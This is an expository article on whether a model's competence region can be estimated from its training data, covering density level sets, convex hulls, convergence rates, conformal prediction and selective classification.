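# Can the region where a learned model is competent be estimated from its training data?

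## Data support, density level sets and competence

A machine learning model is a function fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a prediction. Every model is reliable on some inputs and unreliable on others, and nobody can test it on every input it will receive. One proposal is to draw a boundary around the training data and trust the model only inside it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a lender's automated system assessing a loan applicant who is young, an immigrant and very well educated. If no training example resembles her, she falls outside the convex hull of the data (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point), and a loan officer should review the model's decision.

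The proposal works to the extent that the region the training data cover coincides with the region where the model is right. These regions have different definitions and require different data to estimate.

### The sets and their formulas

Let x be an input, y its correct output (the label) and f the model. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad a prediction is. The most common loss for classifiers is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training pairs (x, y) are drawn from the training distribution P, and P_X is the distribution of the inputs alone.

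The support of the training distribution is the smallest closed set of inputs that holds all the probability. Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021), in *Optimal subgroup selection*, write it as an intersection:

supp(P_X) = ⋂ { K : K is closed and P_X(K) = 1 }

An equivalent test, which Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use, is that a point belongs to the support when every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability. The support therefore includes inputs that are possible but extremely rare. A density level set leaves those out. Where the inputs have a density p, meaning probability per unit of volume, Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, define it as

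Γ(λ) = { x : p(x) > λ }

Setting λ = 0 corresponds to the support, and raising λ shrinks the set towards the regions where the data are densest. In practice, people often choose the share of probability the set should hold, say 95%, which determines λ. A standard use is anomaly detection, where an observation outside Γ(λ) counts as abnormal. For the support, this approach goes back to Devroye and Wise in 1980. Rigollet and Vert call the choice of λ critical but treat it as outside the scope of their paper.

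Neither formula mentions the model. To define where a model is competent one needs its error at a single input, and Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, work with exactly that quantity, the expected loss given the input:

r(x) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x ]

The competence region for a tolerance τ is then

C(τ) = { x : r(x) ≤ τ }

The expectation matters because the same recorded input can have different labels on different occasions. If each input has only one correct label, the region under the 0-1 loss and any tolerance below 1 is the set of inputs on which the model is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues call this set the model scope in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022).

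Nobody observes C(τ) directly. What a developer can have is a validated region, a set V computed from labelled tests that comes with a stated confidence. Reeve and his co-authors had clinical trials in mind, where the task is to find the patients for whom a treatment works, but their condition carries over if one scales the loss to lie between 0 and 1 and treats one minus the loss as the response:

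Pr( V ⊆ C(τ) ) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, the procedure may return a set containing bad inputs in at most 5% of runs. The same paper proves that labels alone are not enough to make this guarantee useful. If the analyst knows only that the expected response changes at a finite rate between inputs, with no upper limit on that rate, then any procedure that meets the guarantee will return a set of probability zero with probability at least 1 − α. The analyst therefore needs an assumption from outside the data about how quickly error can change between tested points.

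The vocabulary in this field is unsettled. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study systems that locate the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image. Their paper, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguishes the model scope from the training distribution and from the operational design domain, which is the written list of conditions under which a system is designed to work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" differently, for an input that does not activate the internal features on which the model's output relies.

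### Why one level set stands in for the other

Γ(λ) and C(τ) are both level sets, meaning sets of points where a function lies on one side of a threshold. For Γ(λ) the function is the data density, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, whereas for C(τ) it is the model's expected error, which cannot be estimated without labels. Statisticians have largely studied the two problems in separate literatures. Guérin et al. also stress that a second network trained on the same images will probably have a different scope, even though the training distribution is the same. A boundary drawn from the density alone is the same however accurate the model is.

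The substitution is practical because training inputs are already available in bulk and failures are harder to collect. Recording a failure requires both a known correct answer and a model that gets it wrong, and good models seldom err on familiar material. One image classifier in the experiments of Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, about a quarter of one percent. That is very few examples for tracing the edge of a region in a space of thousands of dimensions. Designers of runtime monitors (components that check each input or output in use and can reject it) therefore usually work without any examples of unsafe inputs. They fit a one-class classifier, which learns an outline of normal data from the training set, and reject whatever falls outside it.

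Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, explicitly treat familiarity as equivalent to competence. They define the "competence region" as the inputs whose unfamiliarity score falls below a cut-off, set so that 95% of data from the training distribution pass. They then test whether accuracy falls as the score rises.

Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, arrive at a similar place through an inequality. Write "in" for the event that x came from the training distribution and "out" for the opposite. The probability that the model is right at x splits into two terms:

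P(right | x) = P(in | x) · P(right | x, in) + P(out | x) · P(right | x, out)

Training data can't be used to estimate the last factor, so Rajendran and LeVine set it to zero and keep what remains as a lower bound, to err on the side of caution. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) uses the same bound. The bound is algebraically valid because the missing term cannot be negative, but it can be very loose. A model that is right on every unfamiliar input would still score near zero on all of them. Familiarity also supplies only one of the two factors in the remaining term, and estimating the other, P(right | x, in), requires labels.

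### A straight line and two truths

Suppose we fit a straight line to training data whose inputs all lie between 1 and 2 and whose labels equal their inputs. The fitted model is f(x) = x, and the support is the interval [1, 2]. If the true rule is y = x, the model is right everywhere and its competence region is the whole number line. If the true rule is y = |x|, the model is wrong at every negative input (at x = −3 it predicts −3 instead of 3), so its competence region with zero tolerance is [0, ∞).

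Both rules generate the same training pairs. Any procedure that works from those pairs alone must return the same region in both cases, so it can be correct in at most one. Chen and Xia make the general point that the distribution of labels given x is arbitrary outside the support, and nobody can sample it there. Cai et al. likewise treat r(x) as well defined only on the support. Beyond it, competence depends on the rule that governs the labels there, and proofs of correctness require an assumption about that rule.

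There is still a reason to draw the boundary at [1, 2]. If any continuous rule that fits the data is allowed, the true rule could leave the line just above 2 or just below 1, so the support is the only place where all the allowed rules agree. With good reason to believe the rule is linear, the boundary can extend much further. More inputs between 1 and 2 will not settle which assumption is justified.

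Even the cautious version assumes that the model is right inside the support. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [1, 2] and y = x except between 1.4 and 1.6, where y is x + 1 or x − 1 depending on an unrecorded switch that is on half the time. Given enough data, the least-squares line is still y = x. Between 1.4 and 1.6 it is off by 1 every time, and no other function of x alone has a smaller expected absolute error there. Because the input density is constant on [1, 2], a density level set contains either the whole interval or none of it, so no choice of λ excludes only the stretch where the model is wrong.

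Labels would reveal the switch, since a plot of y against x would show the points splitting into two bands. *Data-Driven Subgroup Identification for Linear Regression* (2023) formalizes this kind of inspection as a search for the largest box-shaped region of inputs on which a linear model has small loss. But the training labels help only if the switch was already moving when the engineer gathered the data. If it starts moving only later, neither the training inputs nor the labels will show it.

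Cai and his co-authors list such unrecorded factors among the causes of failure after deployment. In their example, a model that predicts employment from census records is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data come from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They split such a drop into three parts. Maryland may have more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict in West Virginia. People with the same recorded traits may have different chances of being employed in the two states. Maryland may also have people of kinds that were rare or absent in the training data. A boundary around the West Virginia records could address only this last part. The balance probably varies by field. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in the label for the same inputs as prevalent in tabular data, because of missing variables and hidden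 confounders, whereas in computer vision, where people label pictures consistently, mostly the inputs change. If so, a data boundary is more likely to work for photographs than for records about people.

### False acceptance and false refusal

Let A be the set of inputs that a boundary accepts. A false acceptance is an input inside A but outside C(τ), where the model acts and is wrong. A false refusal is an input inside C(τ) but outside A, where the boundary blocks the model although it would have been right. Together, these inputs form the symmetric difference between A and C(τ), whose volume is a usual measure of error for an estimated set. In the example with the hidden switch, the boundary [1, 2] falsely accepts every input between 1.4 and 1.6. If the truth elsewhere is y = x, it also falsely refuses every input outside [1, 2].

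Safety engineers measure the consequences of the two errors separately. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) measures the danger that remains with a monitor in place as residual hazard, and the performance lost to the monitor as availability cost. The two measures should be read together, since a monitor that rejects everything has no residual hazard.

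Most experiments on the subject concern out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a distribution other than the training one. OOD status depends on an input's source rather than its density. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an unusual input may be a rare draw from the training distribution itself. Even a detector that identified every input's source correctly would accept some inputs the model gets wrong and reject some it gets right. Guérin and his co-authors simulated such a detector using test images whose source they knew. When the OOD images showed classes unknown to the classifier, the detector still let through more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median experiment, all of them on images from the training distribution.

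False refusals can be just as common. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran a robot-control model in simulation 1,400 times under changed conditions, such as a different camera angle, lighting, object layout or wording of the instruction. The model completed its task in 751 runs and failed in 649. A boundary that blocked every changed run would have prevented all the failures but also an even larger number of successes.

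An average test score cannot replace a region either. It estimates the mean of r(x) over the test inputs, which doesn't show where the errors occur. With the hidden switch, the error is 1 on the middle stretch, which makes up a fifth of the inputs, and 0 elsewhere, so the mean absolute error is 0.2. The model f(x) = x + 0.2 has the same mean error in a world where y = x throughout. At a tolerance of 0.5, this second model is competent on the whole interval, while the first fails on the middle stretch. At a tolerance of 0.1, the first is competent on four-fifths of the inputs and the second on none. The score also depends on which inputs users send. If most are between 1.4 and 1.6, the first model's mean error rises towards 1, although every input is still inside the support.

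In selective prediction, a model may abstain, so its error is averaged only over the inputs it answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define coverage as the share of inputs that the model answers and selective risk as its mean loss on those inputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they guaranteed an error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence while the model answered about 79% of the test images. The guarantee applies to the average error over the accepted images, provided that the images come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. It could therefore hold even if the accepted set included a small cluster of images that the model almost always misclassified. The condition of Reeve and his co-authors would rule out such a cluster at the chosen confidence.

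Evidence on how closely the boundaries of training data match the limits of a model's competence comes from statistical theory about how fast estimates of a support or level set improve with more data, proofs about what training data can establish, and experiments on images, molecules, maps and language models. Tests of particular models on labelled data, and the operating limits that engineers set for vehicles, aircraft and AI agents, are also relevant to what such boundaries can add in practice.

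## How much data it takes to estimate a support or a level set

Statisticians have worked on estimating the boundaries of supports and level sets since the 1960s, and for the main methods they know how quickly the error falls as the training set grows. The rate depends on which error is measured. When inputs have many dimensions, the volume that an estimated boundary misclassifies shrinks extremely slowly, but the share of familiar inputs that fall outside the boundary is easy to measure in any number of dimensions.

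### How to draw the boundary

The simplest method, that of Devroye and Wise, estimates the support as the union of balls of radius ε around the training inputs. It accepts a new input if it is within ε of at least one training input. If ε is too small, the union has gaps between training inputs, and if ε is too large, the union extends beyond the support. The radius therefore has to shrink as data accumulate, but slowly enough that neighbouring balls still overlap.

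A small change turns this into an estimate of a level set. DBSCAN, a popular clustering algorithm, keeps a ball only if at least k training inputs lie within distance h of its centre. As Wang, Lu and Rinaldo show in *DBSCAN* (2017), this corresponds to choosing the density level

λ = k / (n · V_d · h^d)

where n is the number of training inputs, d is the number of coordinates and V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. With 1,000 points in the plane, h = 0.1 and k = 10, the level is about 0.32.

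The convex hull has no radius to choose. An input z is in the hull if there are non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted average of the training inputs equal to z. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, write this test as a linear program, which a computer can solve without working out the hull's faces. If the true support is convex, the hull of a sample lies inside it, so it is too small. Baldin (2017), in *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation*, corrects the volume for evenly spread points by multiplying it by (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), where n is the number of training points and n₀ is the number in the hull's interior.

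The r-convex hull is what remains after deleting every open ball of radius r that contains no training point, so it can have holes and dents. A very small r leaves little more than the points themselves, and a very large one gives almost the ordinary convex hull. Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves (2019), in *Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, choose r from the data. They take the training points whose estimated density is clearly above the level and those where it is clearly below, then find the largest r for which the r-convex hull of the first group contains no point of the second. Even when the region has the right kind of shape for this method, an estimate from a small sample can miss much of it. In one of Baldin's simulations, the true region was a ring with a disc in its centre and had an area of 0.620. The r-convex hull had an area of 0.307, which the correction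 raised to 0.578.

The plug-in rule first estimates the density everywhere and then applies a threshold. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump K of width h on each training input Xᵢ and adds the bumps up:

p̂(x) = (1 / (n·h^d)) · Σ K((Xᵢ − x) / h)

The estimated level set is the set of x where p̂(x) > λ. This rule is convenient because one density estimate works for every λ, but the estimated set can be badly wrong if the density is flat at level λ. Rigollet and Vert give the example of a density equal to 1/2 on the interval [0, 1] and lower elsewhere. The set where p(x) > 1/2 is empty, but if p̂ is even slightly too high across the interval, the estimated set includes all of it. To prevent this, they raise the threshold by a small offset that shrinks as the sample size n grows.

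Other methods estimate the set directly, without first estimating the density. The excess mass of a set G is its probability minus λ times its volume, and the level set Γ(λ) maximises this quantity. An analyst can estimate the probability by the share of training inputs in G, then search a family of candidate shapes for the one with the largest excess mass. Minimum-volume methods, which Scott and Nowak analysed in 2006, fix a probability, say 95%, and look for the smallest set in the family that holds it. The solution is typically also a density level set. The family has to be limited, because otherwise the smallest set containing 95% of the training inputs is just those inputs, which have zero volume.

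Schölkopf and colleagues published the one-class support vector machine in 2001. It compares inputs through a kernel k(x, x′), usually a function that is near 1 for similar inputs and near 0 for distant ones. The kernel implicitly maps the inputs into another space, where the algorithm looks for a plane that separates them from the origin with as wide a gap as possible. In terms of the original inputs, the machine accepts x when

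Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) ≥ ρ

The algorithm chooses the cut-off ρ and the weights αᵢ, which are non-negative, add up to 1 and may not exceed 1/(νn). The user sets ν between 0 and 1. At most a fraction ν of the training inputs fall outside the boundary, and at least a fraction ν have a positive weight. When ν = 1, all the weights equal 1/n, so the left-hand side is a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. When ν is small, most weights can be zero, so the boundary may depend on relatively few training inputs.

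A support can also be estimated with polynomials. For an input z, Vu, Bachoc and Pauwels (2020), in *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function*, consider all polynomials up to some degree that equal 1 at z, and find the one with the smallest average square on the training inputs. This minimum is close to zero far from the data, so a low value indicates that z lies outside the support. The calculation requires a matrix with one row for every product of coordinates up to the chosen degree, and the number of rows should be smaller than the number of training inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, which gives about 4.7 million rows at degree two, compared with 50,000 training images.

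### The best possible rates

The required sample size n depends on two properties of the density near the level λ. The smoothness β describes how well a polynomial approximates the density locally. With β = 1, the density changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, and with β = 2, its slope also changes at a limited rate. The margin exponent γ describes how steeply the density passes through the level. Formally, for small δ, the points whose density is within δ of λ but not equal to it have total volume at most a constant times δ^γ. A density that crosses the level with a definite slope typically has γ = 1. A smaller γ allows larger regions where the density is almost exactly λ, which makes the boundary harder to locate.

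Rigollet and Vert measure error both by the symmetric difference, which counts all misplaced volume equally, and by excess mass, which weights each misplaced point by |p(x) − λ|, so that mistakes close to the true boundary count for little. With a suitable bandwidth and offset, the plug-in rule achieves

excess mass: n^(−(1+γ)β/(2β+d))

symmetric difference: n^(−γβ/(2β+d)), up to a logarithmic factor

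The exponents come from a trade-off in the kernel estimate. Averaging over a ball of radius h adds a smoothing error of order h^β. About n·h^d training inputs fall in the ball, so random sampling adds an error of order 1/√(n·h^d). The two errors have the same order when h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), giving a density error of order δ = n^(−β/(2β+d)). The rule mostly misplaces points whose true density is within about δ of λ, and by the margin condition these fill a volume of order δ^γ. The excess mass weights these points by |p(x) − λ|, which adds another factor of δ and makes the error of order δ^(1+γ).

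For γβ ≤ 1, Rigollet and Vert also prove that no estimator can beat these rates across the whole class of densities. Their proof divides space into a fine grid and adds tiny bumps and dips to a flat density. Until n is large enough, no method can determine which cells have bumps, and each wrong guess adds to the misplaced volume. The bound therefore applies to any method that relies only on the sample and these assumptions, including support vector machines and neural networks. The condition on γβ matters little in practice, because when γ times the smaller of β and 1 exceeds 1, either the level set or its complement has no interior, so there is no boundary of the usual kind.

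When β = γ = 1, meaning the density has limited slope and does not flatten out where it crosses the level, the symmetric difference falls as n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving it therefore takes 2^(d+2) times as much data, which is 16 times as much for two coordinates, 4,096 times for ten and about 5 × 10^30 times for a hundred.

Estimating the support can be easier than estimating a level set at a positive level λ. *Adaptation to Lowest Density Regions with Application to Support Recovery* (Patschkowski and Rohde, 2016) proves that for densities that fade continuously to zero, the best rate is n^(−γβ/(β+d)), again up to logarithms, and gives a method that attains it for β ≤ 2. At a positive level, an analyst has to distinguish a density slightly above λ from one slightly below, which is hard because counts fluctuate. A region that receives 100 points on average can easily receive 110 by chance. Outside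 the support no points occur at all, so a single observation shows that its surroundings belong to the support. The paper's density estimate exploits this by using a smaller bandwidth where data are thin. A standard kernel estimate with the usual bandwidth does not reach the faster rate at any threshold.

Supports can be easier still to estimate if they have a sharp edge, meaning that the density stays above a positive minimum right up to the boundary. Vu and colleagues cite a 2007 result that the error of the r-convex hull falls as n^(−2/(d+1)) if a ball of fixed radius can roll along both sides of the boundary. The table shows how many times larger the training set must become to halve each error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

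| What is estimated | Rate | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level set, symmetric difference, β = γ = 1 | n^(−1/(d+2)) | 16 | 4,096 | 5.1 × 10^30 |
| Level set, excess mass, β = γ = 1 | n^(−2/(d+2)) | 4 | 64 | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| Support with a fading edge, β = γ = 1 | n^(−1/(d+1)) | 8 | 2,048 | 2.5 × 10^30 |
| Support with a sharp, smooth edge | n^(−2/(d+1)) | 2.8 | 45 | 1.6 × 10^15 |

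In a hundred dimensions, estimating a level set takes an impossibly large amount of data, and estimating a fading support instead only halves that amount. Under the more forgiving assumptions in the other rows, it still takes around 10^15 data points.

These rates describe the hardest densities in each class, and a particular density may be easier. Greater smoothness would also reduce the data needed. With γ = 1, the upper bound of Rigollet and Vert implies that halving the symmetric difference takes about 2^(2+d/β) times the data. For d = 100, this is about 4.5 × 10^15 when β = 2 and only 8 when β = 100. But β = 100 requires the density's first 99 derivatives to be well behaved near the level, which no finite sample can confirm.

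### Convex hulls in many dimensions

The convex hull of the training inputs requires no smoothness assumption, and anyone can check whether real test inputs fall inside it. A 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi suggests that in high dimensions they usually will not. If somewhat fewer than 2^(d/2) points are drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, the probability that every point lies outside the hull of the others approaches 1 as d grows. A new input from the same ball is one more such point, so it will probably fall outside the hull of the training set. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10^15 points.

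When the sample is somewhat larger than the threshold, at least one point probably lies inside the hull of the rest, but a typical new point still falls outside, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) overstate the theorem by saying that above the threshold a new point is almost certain to fall inside.

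*Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* (Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid, 1992) shows that, for large d, the convex hull of uniformly drawn points goes from covering almost none of a d-dimensional cube to almost all of it as the number of points passes about 2.136^d. By this formula, if a lender records 20 independent, evenly spread numbers about each applicant, the hull starts to cover most of the possible applicants at around 4 million records. With 50 numbers, it takes about 3 × 10^16 records.

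Real data are neither uniform nor independent, so Balestriero and colleagues tested the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet. They reduced each image to a small central patch or a blurred, shrunken copy, then measured the share of test images that fell inside the convex hull of the training images. That share dropped roughly exponentially as they kept more pixel values, and became negligible well before they reached the full image.

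They also tried the internal features of a neural network, in case training had arranged the images so that more test images fell inside the hull. They selected features at random from the 512 in a network pretrained on ImageNet. With 10 features, 90% of the ImageNet test images were inside the hull of the roughly one million training images. With 20 features the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

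*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) used whole images and found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the convex hull of its training set. For CIFAR-10, this was still true in the 64 features just before a trained network's final layer. The images were well outside the hull. In pixel space, the farthest was about 3,500 units away, while the two closest training images were 701 units apart and the average pair was 4,838 units apart. A monitor that accepted only inputs inside the hull would have rejected all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although ordinary networks classify most of them correctly.

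With fewer features, the hull does carry some information. Barbiero and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on 109 public data sets, with between 2 and 3,758 features, and compared their F1 scores on test points inside and outside the training hull. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On average, random forests scored 0.88 inside and 0.82 outside, support vector machines 0.85 and 0.76, and logistic regression 0.82 and 0.78. Refusing every outside point would therefore have discarded far more correct answers than errors. Barbiero and colleagues also point out that the test becomes useless when there are more features than training points, because a new point then almost never falls inside the hull.

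### Does low intrinsic dimension help?

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and the ones that look like photographs may lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full pixel space. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. One can estimate it from distances between neighbours, because on a surface with k dimensions, doubling the radius around an input multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^k.

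In 2021, Phillip Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of common image collections at 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. The representations inside language models are similarly low-dimensional. In 2023, Tulchinskii and colleagues estimated the dimension of a model's word representations within a single human-written text at about 9 in several alphabetic languages and about 7 in Chinese. In 2024, Emily Cheng and colleagues found dimensions in the tens across many different texts, in models whose representations have thousands of coordinates.

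Low-dimensional structure may reduce the amount of data needed less for tabular data. In the datasets that Barbiero and colleagues studied, the number of principal components (uncorrelated combinations of features) needed to explain 90% of the variation averaged 63% of the number of features.

Methods based on local distances can benefit from a low intrinsic dimension. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on density clusters for data on well-behaved surfaces, where the rates depend on the intrinsic dimension and on how sharply the surface bends or how closely it approaches itself. If one simply substitutes the intrinsic dimension k for d in the rate for β = γ = 1, halving the symmetric difference takes 2^(k+2) times the data. That factor is about 33,000 for k = 13, 270 million for k = 26 and 3.5 × 10^13 for k = 43. ImageNet's training set has about a million images, so even at k = 26, the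 lower estimate of its dimension, halving the error once would take some 10^14 images. This is far fewer than thousands of raw coordinates would imply, but still out of reach. For k of ten or less, the factor is at most 4,096, and some applications could collect that much more data.

If the data lie on a curved surface, the surface's low dimension does not reduce the number of training points the convex hull needs. Balestriero and colleagues generated points along a one-dimensional curve that wound through more and more dimensions. The number of training points needed to keep new points inside the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained the whole curve. Low dimension helped only when the data lay exactly in a low-dimensional plane, which real data rarely do. Barbiero and colleagues found that data sets with more redundant features had fewer test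 points inside the hull.

A boundary in the original space must also accept inputs within some distance ε of the estimated surface, because a surface has no thickness and a new photograph will almost never lie exactly on it. An image with 3,072 coordinates can leave a 26-dimensional surface in 3,046 independent directions. The boundary accepts departures of up to ε in all of these directions, even though the training inputs hardly vary in them and so provide little evidence about how the model behaves there.

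### The share of familiar inputs outside a region

All these rates concern volume or the position of an edge. A developer who has already fixed a region A, by any method, may instead want to know what share of inputs from the training distribution falls outside it. This requires estimating only a single proportion, since each fresh input either falls outside A or doesn't.

If the true share of inputs outside the region is q, the chance that 1,000 independent held-out inputs all fall inside is (1 − q)^1000, which drops to 5% at q ≈ 0.3%. A developer who finds 0 of 1,000 outside can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of such inputs fall outside. With 5 of 1,000 outside, the bound is about 1%. Finding 0 of 2,000 outside would halve the first bound. These bounds don't depend on the number of coordinates. The held-out inputs must not be used to draw the region, because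 the union of balls contains every training input by construction, so none of them could be counted as outside.

The same arithmetic can be used to detect a bad boundary. All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images fell outside the hull of the training images, so the hull excludes at least 99.97% of such images at the same confidence.

When inputs come in distinct types, the training data alone can provide an estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that the next input belongs to a type that has not occurred yet. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types that occurred exactly once, divided by the number of inputs, n. Suppose a company sorts 10,000 customer questions into types and finds 200 types with a single question each. The estimated chance that the next question is of a new type is 200/10,000, or 2%. The order of the questions is arbitrary, so any of the 10,000 could have come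 last, and its type would then have been new exactly when no other question shared it.

The argument also works for boundaries. The share of training inputs whose nearest neighbour is more than ε away estimates how often a new input will fall outside the union of balls. The share of training points that are corners of the convex hull estimates how often a new input will fall outside the hull. The Good–Turing estimate is useless for exact photographs, because almost no photograph occurs twice and the estimated missing mass is therefore close to 100%. Photographs have to be grouped into types first, and the estimate depends on how they are grouped.

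Conformal prediction uses the counting argument in reverse, choosing the coverage first and then setting the boundary to achieve it. Lei, Robins and Wasserman combined it with kernel density estimates in a 2013 paper. In the simplest version, a developer fits a density estimate on one part of the data and computes its value for each input in another part. With 999 inputs in the second part and a target of 95%, the cut-off is the 50th-lowest value, and the region accepts any input whose estimated density is at least that high. A new input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls below the cut-off at most 5% of the time.

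This guarantee holds for any sample size and however poor the density estimate is. It also holds if the score comes from a deep generative model or the distance to the nearest neighbour. With a poor score, the region still contains 95% of familiar inputs but is much larger than it needs to be. To show that their region is close to the smallest possible, Lei and his co-authors had to assume a smooth density, which brings back the slow rates.

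As with selective prediction, the guarantee holds on average over inputs, and here also over repeated samples, so a region with 95% coverage could exclude an entire group that makes up 2% of applicants. Without further assumptions, no method can usefully extend the guarantee to every individual input.

If at most 0.3% of familiar inputs fall outside A, the boundary falsely refuses at most 0.3% of them, whichever model it protects. This bound requires no labels. Coverage doesn't limit false acceptances in the same way, since a region that accepts everything has perfect coverage. False acceptances include foreign inputs that land inside A, and a sample of familiar inputs contains none of those.

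Even a boundary that looks tight can enclose far more than the region of familiar inputs. Suppose the training inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1 in 100 dimensions. One boundary follows the cube exactly, and another extends each side by 5% at both ends. Both contain every familiar input, so a test on 1,000 held-out inputs would find none outside either boundary. But the larger box has 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000, times the volume of the cube, so an input chosen at random from it would be foreign more than 99.99% of the time, compared with 17% in two dimensions.

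To estimate an upper limit on how often a boundary accepts foreign inputs, a developer needs a sample of them. If the boundary rejects all of 1,000 independent images from a camera with a cracked lens, it accepts at most about 0.3% of that camera's images, at 95% confidence. This result gives no bound for a camera with a different fault.

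## What training data can prove about correctness

A developer who knows the exact support of the training distribution still cannot prove whether a model is correct on an unlabelled input without an assumption about the rule that governs the labels. Depending on the assumption, the region where correctness can be proved may stay close to the training data, extend far beyond the support, or exclude part of the support's interior.

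### With no assumptions

If each input consists of 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. A training set with correct labels for 10,000 of them leaves 1,038,576 unlabelled. Each of those could be 0 or 1, so 2^1,038,576 different rules fit the data. Whatever a model predicts on an unlabelled input, exactly half of these rules make the prediction wrong, whether or not the input is inside the support. One of the rules makes the model wrong on every unlabelled input.

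For numerical inputs, one can write the competing rules down. If f fits the training points x₁, …, xₙ on a line, then so does

f(x) + c · (x − x₁)(x − x₂) ⋯ (x − xₙ)

for every value of c. The rules agree at the training points and nowhere else. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, proves a related result about the convex hull of the training data. If a polynomial classifier may have a high enough degree, infinitely many versions of it are nearly identical inside the hull and differ outside.

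A trained network implements one of these functions. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, attributes which one to inductive biases, meaning preferences that come from the architecture, the optimiser, the order of the training data and similar design decisions. Understanding these biases would help predict what a model will output on unfamiliar inputs. Whether the output is correct also depends on whether the world follows the same pattern.

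### Answering only when all consistent rules agree

Training data can prove some answers correct if we assume that the true rule belongs to a known class of candidates, called hypotheses. The hypotheses that match every training label form the version space V. If they all give the same answer at an input, that answer must be right, because the true rule is one of them.

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, turned this idea into a learning method that outputs a program whose answers are yes, no or "I don't know". They call a learner reliable if its program never gives a wrong yes or no. A program that always returns "I don't know" meets this definition trivially, so they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's program returns "I don't know" on less than a fraction ε of inputs.

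Their example is learning who counts as a dependent for US income tax. A teacher starts with simple parts of the definition, such as "my child or my parent". For each part, the learner keeps a list of all the formulas that fit the examples, and it uses that part in later lessons only when all the formulas on the list give the same answer. The finished program may then output "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, instead of guessing.

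The simplest case is a threshold on a line. Suppose a glue sets only above some unknown temperature, and a laboratory tests it at random temperatures between 0 and 40 °C. The highest temperature at which it fails to set is 18 °C, and the lowest at which it sets is 21 °C. Every threshold that fits these results lies between those two values. All of them give the same predictions at 10 °C, where the glue fails, and at 30 °C, where it sets. They also give the same predictions outside the tested range, such as failure at −50 °C and setting at 500 °C. Their predictions differ only between 18 and 21 °C.

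The model can therefore be proved correct everywhere except in a gap in the middle of the tested range. A boundary drawn around the training data would wrongly include this gap and exclude the extremes.

The gap shrinks quickly. A new test at a random temperature falls inside it only if that test becomes the highest failure or the lowest success so far. At most two of the n + 1 tests can hold those positions, and each test is equally likely to be the newest, so the probability is at most 2/(n + 1), or about 0.2% after 1,000 tests.

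The answers at extreme temperatures depend entirely on the assumption. If the glue burns at 500 °C, every threshold consistent with the data gives the same wrong answer there, and no number of tests between 0 and 40 °C will reveal the mistake.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved that no other strategy can answer more inputs with the same certainty. The region in which this strategy answers is

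A(V) = { x : h(x) = h′(x) for all h and h′ in V }

At any input outside A(V), at least two surviving hypotheses disagree. Either could be the true rule, so no strategy can guarantee a correct answer there. In the notation of *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015), the best possible coverage is therefore 1 − P(DIS(V)), where DIS(V) is the region of disagreement and P(DIS(V)) is the probability that an input falls in it.

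As long as the true rule is in the class and does not change, the strategy makes no errors on inputs from any distribution, including one chosen by an adversary. A distribution shift can only make it abstain more often.

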